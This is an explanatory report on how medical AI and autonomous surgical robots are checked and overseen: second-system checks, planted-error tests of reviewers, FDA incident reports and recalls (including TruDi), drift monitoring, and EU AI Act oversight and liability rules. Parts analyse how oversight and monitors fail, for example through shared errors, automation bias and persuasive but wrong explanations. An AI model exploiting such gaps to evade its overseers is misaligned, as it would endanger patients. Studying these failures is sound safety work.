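A second AI system can check the first. If each is wrong in 2% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 4 cases out of 10,000. But if half of the first system's errors have a cause that also misleads the second, both will be wrong in about 100.

AutoAnalysis is itself an example of this method. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, then another agent, built on a different family of models, checked a sample and closely agreed with them. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors, and their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

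Two systems can also share a bad input. The thyroid review describes an experiment where 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. A second system would often have failed on the same poor images too, so it would need its own scan or a different kind of test.

Another method is to make the system support its answer with smaller claims that a less able person can check. A surgeon may not be able to judge a robot's whole plan, but can check its claim that exactly two tubes enter the gallbladder against the images it provides. A research agent might support its answer with lines of code and passages from papers.

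Evidence on whether AI explanations help human reviewers is mixed. In AutoAnalysis, people gained more from an AI that explained its output. But the medical education review reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that most earlier studies measured whether a model's diagnosis was right and neglected how its explanation affected the doctor. An explanation probably helps when it gives the reviewer something to look up or measure, and does harm when it is merely persuasive.

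Even true claims can lead to a false conclusion. The research agent Kosmos was much less accurate in its interpretations than in its statements about data, so a reviewer who checked only the data would have missed many of its errors. Checking claims also fails if the reviewer and the system learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, or if the system leaves out a fact that would change the conclusion.

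Later patient outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's ability. A hospital can compare outcomes when surgeons followed the AI with outcomes when they overruled it. But surgeons probably overrule it more often in difficult cases, so for a fair comparison the hospital would choose at random between the AI's option and the surgeon's in some of the disagreements where both are acceptable.

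Zhou gives a small example of an audit that changed practice. Her unit at Stanford tried polyp-marking software for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and then stopped using it. The audit worked because doctors find adenomas every day and a laboratory confirms them within days. An audit of bile duct injuries would take years. And if everyone involved believes a certain complaint after surgery is harmless, nobody will record it as a bad outcome.

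Testers can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting wrong outputs for them to find. The mammography experiment used this method, as did *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that randomly gave doctors either sound advice or advice containing mistakes. Hospitals could do the same with recorded operations or old scans, where a missed error can't hurt anyone.

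The tests need to be fairly large. If a surgeon catches 10 out of 20 planted errors, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The tests also need plenty of correct outputs, or a surgeon could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Frequent planted errors may make people more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, which would raise both *d* and *f*.

A more serious limit is that testers can plant only the errors they can think of. A surgeon might learn to spot a clip on the wrong tube every time and still miss a mistake that no surgeon has ever made. Testers can narrow this gap by replaying errors the system made, once later outcomes or a second system have revealed them. Errors that all these methods miss will not appear in the test, so the reviewers' score will be too high.

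## Incident reports, recalls and software updates after approval

Some errors go unnoticed, both in trials and by the supervising surgeon, until many hospitals have used a device. Post-market surveillance is the collection of evidence on a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. In the United States, much of it depends on people noticing and reporting problems.

### How a problem reaches the regulator

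If a navigation system displays an instrument in the wrong place and the surgeon injures the patient, someone at the hospital has to suspect the device and tell its manufacturer, which then has to tell the FDA. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the duty to report depends on who knows about the problem and how serious it is.

| Who knows | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
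|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer | No duty to report |
| Importer | Must tell both | Must tell both | Must tell the manufacturer |
| Manufacturer | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA if a repeat could cause serious harm |
| Individual doctor or patient | May report | May report | May report |

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* puts the number of reports at several hundred thousand a year. A typical entry gives the device, date, type of event, reporter's description and whether the manufacturer examined the device. MAUDE has public fields for the model and lot number, but none specifically for the software version or whether an AI feature was switched on.

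The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = operations × events per operation × share of events reported × reports per event

MAUDE provides only the total number of reports. That number can rise because a device has become more dangerous, but also because surgeons use it more, publicity makes them more likely to report, or several people report the same event. The FDA therefore warns against using the reports to calculate rates, track rates over time or compare devices.

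An incident report records that someone suspected the device, often before anyone had examined it, so it doesn't establish a cause. Some AI errors may never lead to a report, because a surgeon who trusts a wrong display may blame the injury on difficult anatomy.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

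Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports to the FDA about TruDi before and after AI was added to it. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

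Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure to widen a sinus opening in June 2022, and her lawsuit says TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit claims that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order restricts access to the supporting material.

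Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026. Searches up to October 2026 found no verdict or settlement, and no FDA finding that the AI had injured anyone.

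Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons had used TruDi three times as often and been three times as likely to report a problem, the same rise would have occurred with no change in safety. The two strokes add little to the comparison because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the strokes could have resulted from the device or from something else the operations had in common.

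TruDi's display has also been inaccurate for reasons unrelated to AI. Before the change, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration faults made the system show the tip at the wrong angle (*Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*). In October 2025, Integra began another recall because certain versions of an adapter and a patient tracker might not be accurate enough when used together (*FDA recall Z-0420-2026*, 2025).

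TruDi was recalled in September 2023 because, with certain software, it showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The possible harms included leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull, the same kinds of injury as in the later reports. The FDA gave the cause as "software design change", a category that covers changes with or without AI, so it is unclear whether AI was involved.

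Integra is right that the reports don't prove the AI injured anyone. They don't show that it was safe either.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the number of operations. The reports include one injury before AI was introduced and at least 10 after. The table uses these counts as reported and shows what they would mean under three invented assumptions about the number of operations.

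| Operations before AI | Operations after AI | Injuries per 10,000, before and after | Chance of so uneven a split if the true rate stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 and 10 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 and 3.3 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 and 1 | 74% |

With equal use, the rise would be hard to put down to chance. If use had tripled, chance could easily explain it.

Even a real rise in incidents after a software update wouldn't show that the AI caused it, because an update can contain many other changes. Investigators would need to know the software version used in each operation, the revision of every attached instrument and whether the surgeon used the AI features. They could then compare operations on the same version with and without those features, adjusting for case difficulty because surgeons may use them more often in harder cases.

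The device's log can help explain a single injury. It should show where the display put the instrument, how well the system had matched the scan to the patient, and what path it suggested. A scan after the operation would show where the damage was. If the display had put the instrument somewhere other than the damaged site, engineers could replay the log with the AI turned off. If the error persisted, it would have a cause other than the AI, such as a badly calibrated tracker.

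Recordings can help in reviewing incident reports, as in the case of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors. Reuters found at least 16 reports that the monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others were data display problems. But Medtronic was judging its own product, and it declined to explain every incident fully.

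Independent review needs qualified staff. Current and former employees told Reuters that the FDA's main unit for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The US health department says the FDA is recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards as before.

### What recalls show

A recall can mean correcting a device, for instance with a software fix, or removing it from use. The survey of FDA records by Windecker and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, after a median of 1.2 years. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 devices a few months later and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls, counting a device again each time it appeared under a new recall number. Diagnostic or measurement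 errors accounted for 109 of the 182.

Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

The early peak in recalls remains when an analysis allows for the fact that many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. An estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. A hospital that waited a year before buying would avoid a large share of first recalls, but a device's faults emerge only if somebody uses it.

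Lee, Kramer and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does take hardware into account. It covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied, so it doesn't independently confirm the recall count.

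| Clinical study in the FDA's public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated not to exist | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is about threefold, but after adjustment for other features, devices with no information had a recall hazard (the rate of recall over time) 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

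Hardware made a much larger difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. Some recalls of AI devices may therefore have been for hardware faults, such as a bad cable or sensor.

The adjusted figure could also be too low. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, to avoid false findings among more than 30 factors. It also adjusts for problems reported after approval. If poor validation leads to these problems and they lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor validation on recalls.

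Neither paper shows that the lack of a clinical study causes recalls. Careless companies might both skip studies and write bad software, and requiring a study might not fix the software. Some companies may have done studies that don't appear in the public record. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company that monitors its device closely will find more to correct. There are good reasons to require validation, but these figures don't show how many recalls it would prevent.

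For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report in MAUDE or entry among the European safety notices they searched. They matched entries by name, so they may have missed some.

The causes companies give for recalls are rarely specific to AI. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls, of which 68 (42%) were due to software design and 37 (23%) were still being investigated by companies. They describe software changes as a substantial contributor, but the two categories for such changes contain only seven recalls.

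### Monitoring for drift

Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time at one hospital. Windecker and colleagues argue that AI devices therefore need continuous monitoring even in the hospital that supplied their training data.

A hospital using an autonomous robot could track several quantities, because the ones that matter most take longest to arrive.

| What to track | When it is available | What it can miss |
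|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness, camera model and patients' ages | Immediately | Changes that look ordinary, such as a new surgical technique |
| Outputs, such as alarm rates and chosen actions | Immediately | Errors the system makes at a steady rate |
| Approvals, overrides and takeovers | Immediately | Errors the surgeon also misses |
| Complications and repeat operations | Weeks or months later | Patients who go to another hospital |

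Suppose a hospital does 20 robotic operations a week and counts complications after 90 days. About 260 more patients will have had surgery before the results for the first week are complete. Including recent patients too early makes the robot seem to be improving, because their complications haven't appeared yet.

A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose surgeons normally take over in a share *p* of operations, and the hospital does *n* operations a month. A common upper limit is

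*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a normal takeover rate of 5% and 100 operations a month, the chart's upper limit is 11.5%, so 12 takeovers in a month would prompt an investigation. A false alarm would occur about once every 19 years. But if the takeover rate doubled to 10%, the chart would have only a 30% chance of showing it in any given month. A fall in takeovers also needs investigating, since it could mean that the robot has improved or that surgeons have stopped watching closely.

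For rare injuries, a cumulative chart works better because it carries evidence forward from one month to the next. To detect a rise in bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.9%, the hospital could add 1.10 to a running total for each injury and subtract 0.006 for each operation without one, never letting the total fall below zero. The weights reflect how much more or less likely each result is at the higher rate than at the lower one. With a threshold of 3, the chart would raise an alarm after three injuries with fewer than 50 uninjured patients between them, or four with fewer than about 230.

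Monitoring can lead to harmful updates when doctors act on a system's predictions. Suppose a system correctly predicts a 40% risk of a bowel leak for each of 100 patients. Surgeons respond with extra precautions that halve the risk, and only 20 patients have a leak. The system appears to overestimate the risk, so an engineer recalibrates it to predict 20%. If surgeons then decide that 20% is too low to justify the precautions, 40 of the next 100 such patients will have a leak.

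The hospital can avoid this mistake by recording what surgeons did after each prediction and not recalibrating the model on treated patients as if they were untreated. Where it is unclear whether a precaution helps, randomly assigning it would show both its effect and the risk without it. The same problem affects robots. If a surgeon stops a robot before it cuts the wrong duct, the patient does well, and the operation looks like a success on a chart of injuries.

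### Changes agreed in advance

When drift or a fault appears, the maker will want to update the software. A significant change normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, US law has also let a maker obtain approval for specified future changes through a predetermined change control plan. For a gallbladder robot, the process would work like this:

1. The maker describes each planned change, such as retraining the vision model for a new endoscope. The change has to keep the device within its intended use, so the plan couldn't turn the robot into one for kidney surgery.
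2. It writes a protocol that says what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests would control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. For each update, the maker follows the protocol and documents the results. If the update passes, it can go to hospitals without another submission.
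6. If the update fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new submission.

This lets a maker fix a known weakness sooner, but a series of small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose an update passes if it lowers the robot's success at identifying the cystic duct by no more than 1 percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates could pass while success fell from 95% to 85%. To prevent this, the maker should compare every update with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one.

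Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful one will pass testing. If one update in ten makes the robot worse and the tests miss a fifth of those, 2% of updates make it worse without being detected. After 50 updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them was harmful and went undetected. Reusing the same test cases raises the risk, because developers gradually fit the model to them.

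The TruDi recalls of 2023 and 2025 show that parts that may work separately can fail in combination. With three software versions, four instrument revisions and three tracker revisions in use, there are 36 combinations to test. Makers could program a robot not to start with an untested combination. They could also release each update to a few hospitals first and keep the old version ready to restore between operations.

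### What an autonomous operation should record

The following minimum record is a proposal based on the gaps described above, not an existing standard.

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Every operation, including uneventful ones | What is the rate of failure? |
| Versions of all software and hardware, and which AI features were on | Did an update or an untested combination cause the problem? |
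| Video, instrument positions and any force readings, on one clock | What happened, and in what order? |
| Each instruction and the movement planned next | What was the robot trying to do? |
| Monitor scores, thresholds and alarms | Did the system detect the failure in time? |
| Approvals, overrides and takeovers, with the action each one allowed or stopped | Did the surgeon prevent the error, miss it or add one? |
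| Complications, linked to the operation for at least 90 days | Was the patient harmed? |

Apart from the video, most of this would take up little space. A robot like SRT-H, which chooses an instruction every three seconds, would produce only 1,200 an hour.

The robot should write the record as it works, so that a crash doesn't erase the last few seconds. The hospital should keep its own copy in a form that neither it nor the maker can alter unnoticed, because both may have an interest in what an investigation finds. Investigators should also be able to rerun the exact software version on the recorded inputs, so makers have to keep old versions.

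Even a complete record would show what the robot did more clearly than why. An instruction to clip the left tube shows the intended action, but not which image features led the robot to identify that tube as the cystic duct. Investigators could test possible explanations by altering the recorded images, for example by removing a patch of blood, and checking whether the robot still makes the same choice.

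## What the law requires of makers, hospitals and surgeons

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery on its own. A surgeon clears the tissue around both, starts the robot and watches it work. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a special category for such a machine, so the company, the hospital and the surgeon would have to follow existing rules on devices, doctors and, in Europe, AI.

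### Three routes to the American market

| Route | What the maker has to show | The difficulty for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate | No robot on sale finds and cuts a bile duct by itself |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, but general rules and rules for this type of device can control the risk | A wrong cut can cause lifelong injury |
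| Premarket approval | The maker's own evidence, normally from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Time and cost |

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, from I (low) to III (high). Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots, all in class II, of which 44 reached the market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. The precedent dates from 1993, when the FDA cleared AESOP, an arm that held the surgeon's camera. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because a surgeon continuously controls the instruments, which wouldn't be true of the gallbladder robot.

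The company might name the da Vinci as its predicate, since surgeons use it to remove gallbladders too. But under 510(k), new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA would probably reject the comparison, because the main question with a da Vinci is whether the instruments follow the surgeon's hands, while with the new robot it is whether the software can tell the cystic duct from the main bile duct.

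A company could also approach full autonomy in small steps. It might first get clearance for an arm that lines up the clip applier with a spot the surgeon marks, then for one that suggests the spot, then for one that places the clip without the surgeon's confirmation. Each version would resemble the one before, but the last would differ greatly from the first. Lee and colleagues warn that this "predicate creep" already occurs in surgical robotics.

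De Novo is plausible if the surgeon has to approve every clip and cut, because today's more autonomous robots also depend on a surgeon's review. If the robot can cut without the surgeon's sign-off, premarket approval seems more likely. A competitor can use a De Novo robot as the predicate for its own, so the FDA would need to require clinical data for every device of that type. Otherwise, the second gallbladder robot might reach hospitals on bench tests alone.

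In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage the software over its lifetime. Makers should check whether a final version has replaced it. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues point out in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that the agency's guidance on change control plans for such devices is already final. Neither draft nor final guidance binds makers, so the legal tests are still the ones in the table.

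### Permission for the first operations

To test the robot on patients, the company needs an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a study. The robot would count as a significant-risk device because a fault could seriously injure a participant. The company has to send the FDA its earlier test results and the study plan. It may start the study 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, but it also needs approval from an institutional review board and each participant's informed consent.

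If the design is still changing, the company can propose an early feasibility study, often with fewer than ten patients. Such a study is useful for improving the robot but provides almost no evidence that it is safe, because even ten operations without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

### Who supervises the robot's judgement

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, and the states decide who may practise medicine. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner chooses to use a legally marketed device on a patient. If the FDA approved the robot only for mildly inflamed gallbladders, a surgeon could still use it on a severely inflamed one. A state medical board could discipline the surgeon for poor practice, but no board examines or licenses the robot, so none can suspend it from practice.

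Lee and colleagues report a concern that highly autonomous robots might count as practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. They want medical societies to work with the FDA and engineers to decide how to evaluate such robots. Societies can write standards, but only state boards can grant or withdraw a medical licence.

The FDA can restrict a device to trained users or certain facilities if safety requires it, and hospitals decide which surgeons may use which equipment. A hospital also regularly reviews whether each surgeon should keep operating, but nobody has a matching duty to re-examine the robot's decision-making.

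### European device rules

In the European Union, the company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, it must first have the product assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

The classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III. The gallbladder robot could well be in class III, because one rule puts a treatment device there if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines what it does to the patient. Like automatic defibrillators, the usual example, the robot interprets what it detects and acts on the result. The company might argue for class IIb on the grounds that the surgeon has already made the diagnosis. Makers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation, which for this robot would need a national authority's permission and an ethics review.

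These rules may change. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would lower the risk class of some software and of reusable surgical instruments. It would also let makers rely more on published studies, bench tests and computer models, and would extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. An autonomous robot wouldn't obviously qualify for a lower class, but its maker could try to use the wider range of evidence.

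### What the AI Act requires of overseers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body has to assess. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

| What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do | What this would mean for the gallbladder robot |
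|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | The surgeon knows that the robot has not learned from crossed or branching arteries, for example |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes cases where the robot is confidently wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The display shows which tube the robot is about to cut |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can operate by hand instead, although nobody can reverse a cut |
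| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The robot keeps its grip on a bleeding vessel when it stops |

Article 26 requires deployers, here hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A junior doctor who can't overrule the hospital's choice of robot wouldn't qualify, nor would a surgeon who has never practised taking over from the robot.

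Hospitals also have to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for surgery, because a patient may need a bile duct reconstruction many months after the operation and may sue even later. By then, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the logs unless another law required it to keep them.

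### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law gives equal protection |
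| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products that the AI Act regulates mostly through other laws, but the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. The robot's notified body will therefore check the AI requirements as part of its device assessment.

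The Commission can now limit some of these requirements, including Article 14, where device law protects people at least as well. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, so the hospital's duties will remain even if the maker's are reduced. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to train staff about AI, so hospitals have to support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee the AI to be competent.

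A robot that goes on sale before August 2028 can stay exempt from the high-risk duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model sold after that date. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Omnibus doesn't define how large a change ends the exemption. A maker might therefore postpone a useful software update for fear of triggering the duties. Public hospitals may lose the exemption in 2030 if they count as public authorities.

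The EU has not settled which law should mainly govern AI in medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Makers would then have one main set of rules. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports support at a conference in Barcelona for a simpler system. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wants medical devices to stay under the AI Act. Its position is easier to defend for an autonomous robot than for simple software, unless device law gains an oversight duty as specific as Article 14 of the AI Act.

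The Act may not cover research agents at all, because it exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent that proposes drug targets could qualify for this exemption, but the gallbladder robot could not once hospitals used it for ordinary care.

### Oversight with seconds to act

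A stop button helps only if the surgeon can press it in time. Suppose a surgeon takes between 2 and 10 seconds to notice a problem and stop the robot, with every time in that range equally likely. The surgeon will prevent a quarter of the wrong cuts if the scissors close 4 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and none if they close after 1 second.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight to prevent or reduce risks to health. A stop button that nobody could press in time wouldn't reduce those risks. The maker could still argue that a working button, a clear display and a trained surgeon are enough, because the article calls for measures in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy and doesn't require the overseer to catch every error. No court has yet had to settle this for a medical device, because the duty doesn't apply to such devices until 2028.

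Approval before each irreversible step and automatic limits on force and movement, described earlier, would make the duty easier to meet. Nagy and Haidegger argue that at level 3 and above, a robot has to recognise an emergency itself and either resolve it or ask the surgeon to take over. If the request came too late, the surgeon would become responsible without gaining control.

A description of the robot's controls can't show whether oversight works, because surgeons may still approve wrong cuts. A regulator could therefore ask the maker for results from tests in which the robot proposes deliberately wrong cuts and surgeons have only as much time to catch them as the robot normally allows.

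### Who pays when the patient is injured

An injured patient can usually bring two kinds of claim. A negligence claim is about whether the surgeon or hospital took reasonable care, and a product liability claim is about whether the robot was defective.

| What happened | Question about the surgeon | Question about the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon followed the robot, and the cut was wrong | Would a competent surgeon have seen the mistake? | Why did the robot misidentify the tube? |
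| The surgeon overrode a correct plan and caused an injury | Was there a good reason to distrust the robot? | Did false alarms or a confusing display cause the override? |
| The surgeon didn't stop a wrong cut | Was there time to notice and act? | Did the design depend on an impossible reaction? |

Courts generally judge surgeons against accepted practice, which today means cutting by hand. A surgeon therefore has a good defence for overriding the robot and using the usual technique, even if the robot was right, and a weaker one for following it in making an unusual cut. This gives surgeons a reason to override too often, which would harm patients if the robot were better. The incentive could reverse if strong evidence led the profession to accept using the robot as normal practice.

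A surgeon who had one second to prevent a cut probably wasn't negligent for failing to do so. The hospital might still be negligent, for example if it assigned that surgeon to watch three robots at once. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that it may become unclear who is in charge when AI gives everyone in the room more information. The hospital should decide before the operation who is responsible for stopping the robot.

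In the United States, the approval route also affects who may have to compensate an injured patient. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims about the design and warnings of a device cleared through 510(k). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval blocks many such claims. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, therefore gives the maker the most protection. A patient injured by an approved device could be left with a claim only against the surgeon or hospital, unless the maker had broken FDA requirements.

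The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and a patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The patient still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case.
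- If the maker refuses, or the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
- The maker can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one that safety required.

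A robot first sold in 2027 would fall under these liability rules from the start, but it might never have to meet Article 14 unless its design changed significantly after the high-risk duties began. Where Article 14 applies, a robot without effective oversight could break a mandatory safety rule, and the patient could use that to establish a defect. The maker may still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The directive doesn't cover a surgeon's own negligence, which falls under national law.

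### What the patient should know

Consent rules for ordinary care vary between American states and between EU countries. In some American states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and in others, what a reasonable doctor would disclose. A patient would probably want to know that a machine will decide where to cut, even if surgeons came to regard it as routine.

The AI Act's duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions, which the Commission mentions in its summary of Article 26, covers a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not medical devices as such. A hospital therefore can't rely on the Act when deciding what to disclose about the robot.

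A useful conversation before the operation would cover:

- which steps the robot performs, and whether the surgeon approves each cut or only watches
- where the surgeon will be, and how often they have used this robot and taken over from it
- how many patients have had the operation with this version, and what went wrong
- whether those patients had similar anatomy and disease
- what happens if the robot stops
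- whether the patient can choose an ordinary operation instead

The surgeon should explain the evidence to the patient in plain numbers. If the robot has operated on 300 people without a bile duct injury, the surgeon could say, "We have seen no injuries so far, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. With surgeons, it is about 1 in 300 or lower." Calling the robot "superhuman" because it places clips more accurately would mislead the patient, since accurate placement doesn't show that it chooses the right tube.

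Surgeons should tell patients whether a person or the robot will do the cutting, because some patients would refuse the operation on that basis. They have good reason to leave out how the robot's model works, since they don't explain the software in every stapler and a long list of disclosures could frighten or confuse people.

### The United Kingdom

The British regulator, the MHRA, accepts many devices that carry a CE mark, so a robot approved in Europe could also be sold in Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. A trial of an unapproved robot would need an ethics review, and the MHRA would have 60 days to object.

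The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so hospitals' duties come mainly from device, health and negligence law. Patients can also claim for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed before surgical robots used AI. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Under that test, a surgeon would find it hard to justify hiding a robot's role in an operation.

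### What surgeons propose

Guzman and colleagues propose three tiers of regulation in a draft that the surgeons' society SAGES hosts on its website. Training simulators and planning software would be low-risk, and live guidance systems would be moderate-risk. The top tier would include any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself, and its makers would need De Novo or premarket approval and evidence from randomised trials. Guzman and colleagues argue that surgery needs stricter rules than diagnosis because there may be no time to check a wrong recommendation before someone acts on it.

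They also want professional societies to help choose the measures of success, so that regulators judge a robot by patients' outcomes as well as technical scores. This would address a weakness in current testing. But surgeons may have a financial interest in how quickly robots take over their work, so patients and independent statisticians should have a say too.

The draft's tiers overlap, since "semi-autonomous" devices appear in both the moderate and the high tier. The high tier's examples also include Versius, a robot that a surgeon controls throughout. Under these definitions, the maker of the gallbladder robot could add an approval button and argue for the moderate tier, even if surgeons pressed it without looking. A clearer rule would put a robot in the high tier unless its maker had shown that the approvals catch errors.

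Cost is the main objection to strict approval. Lee and colleagues warn that premarket approval could shut out small companies and leave specialties with small markets further behind. Randomised trials would add to the cost, because it would take more than 31,000 patients to show that a robot halves a bile duct injury rate of 0.3%. Regulators could accept a smaller trial that measures all serious complications if the maker tracks bile duct injuries in every patient after approval. The first few thousand patients would then bear some of the risk that a larger trial would have measured, and their consent forms should state this.
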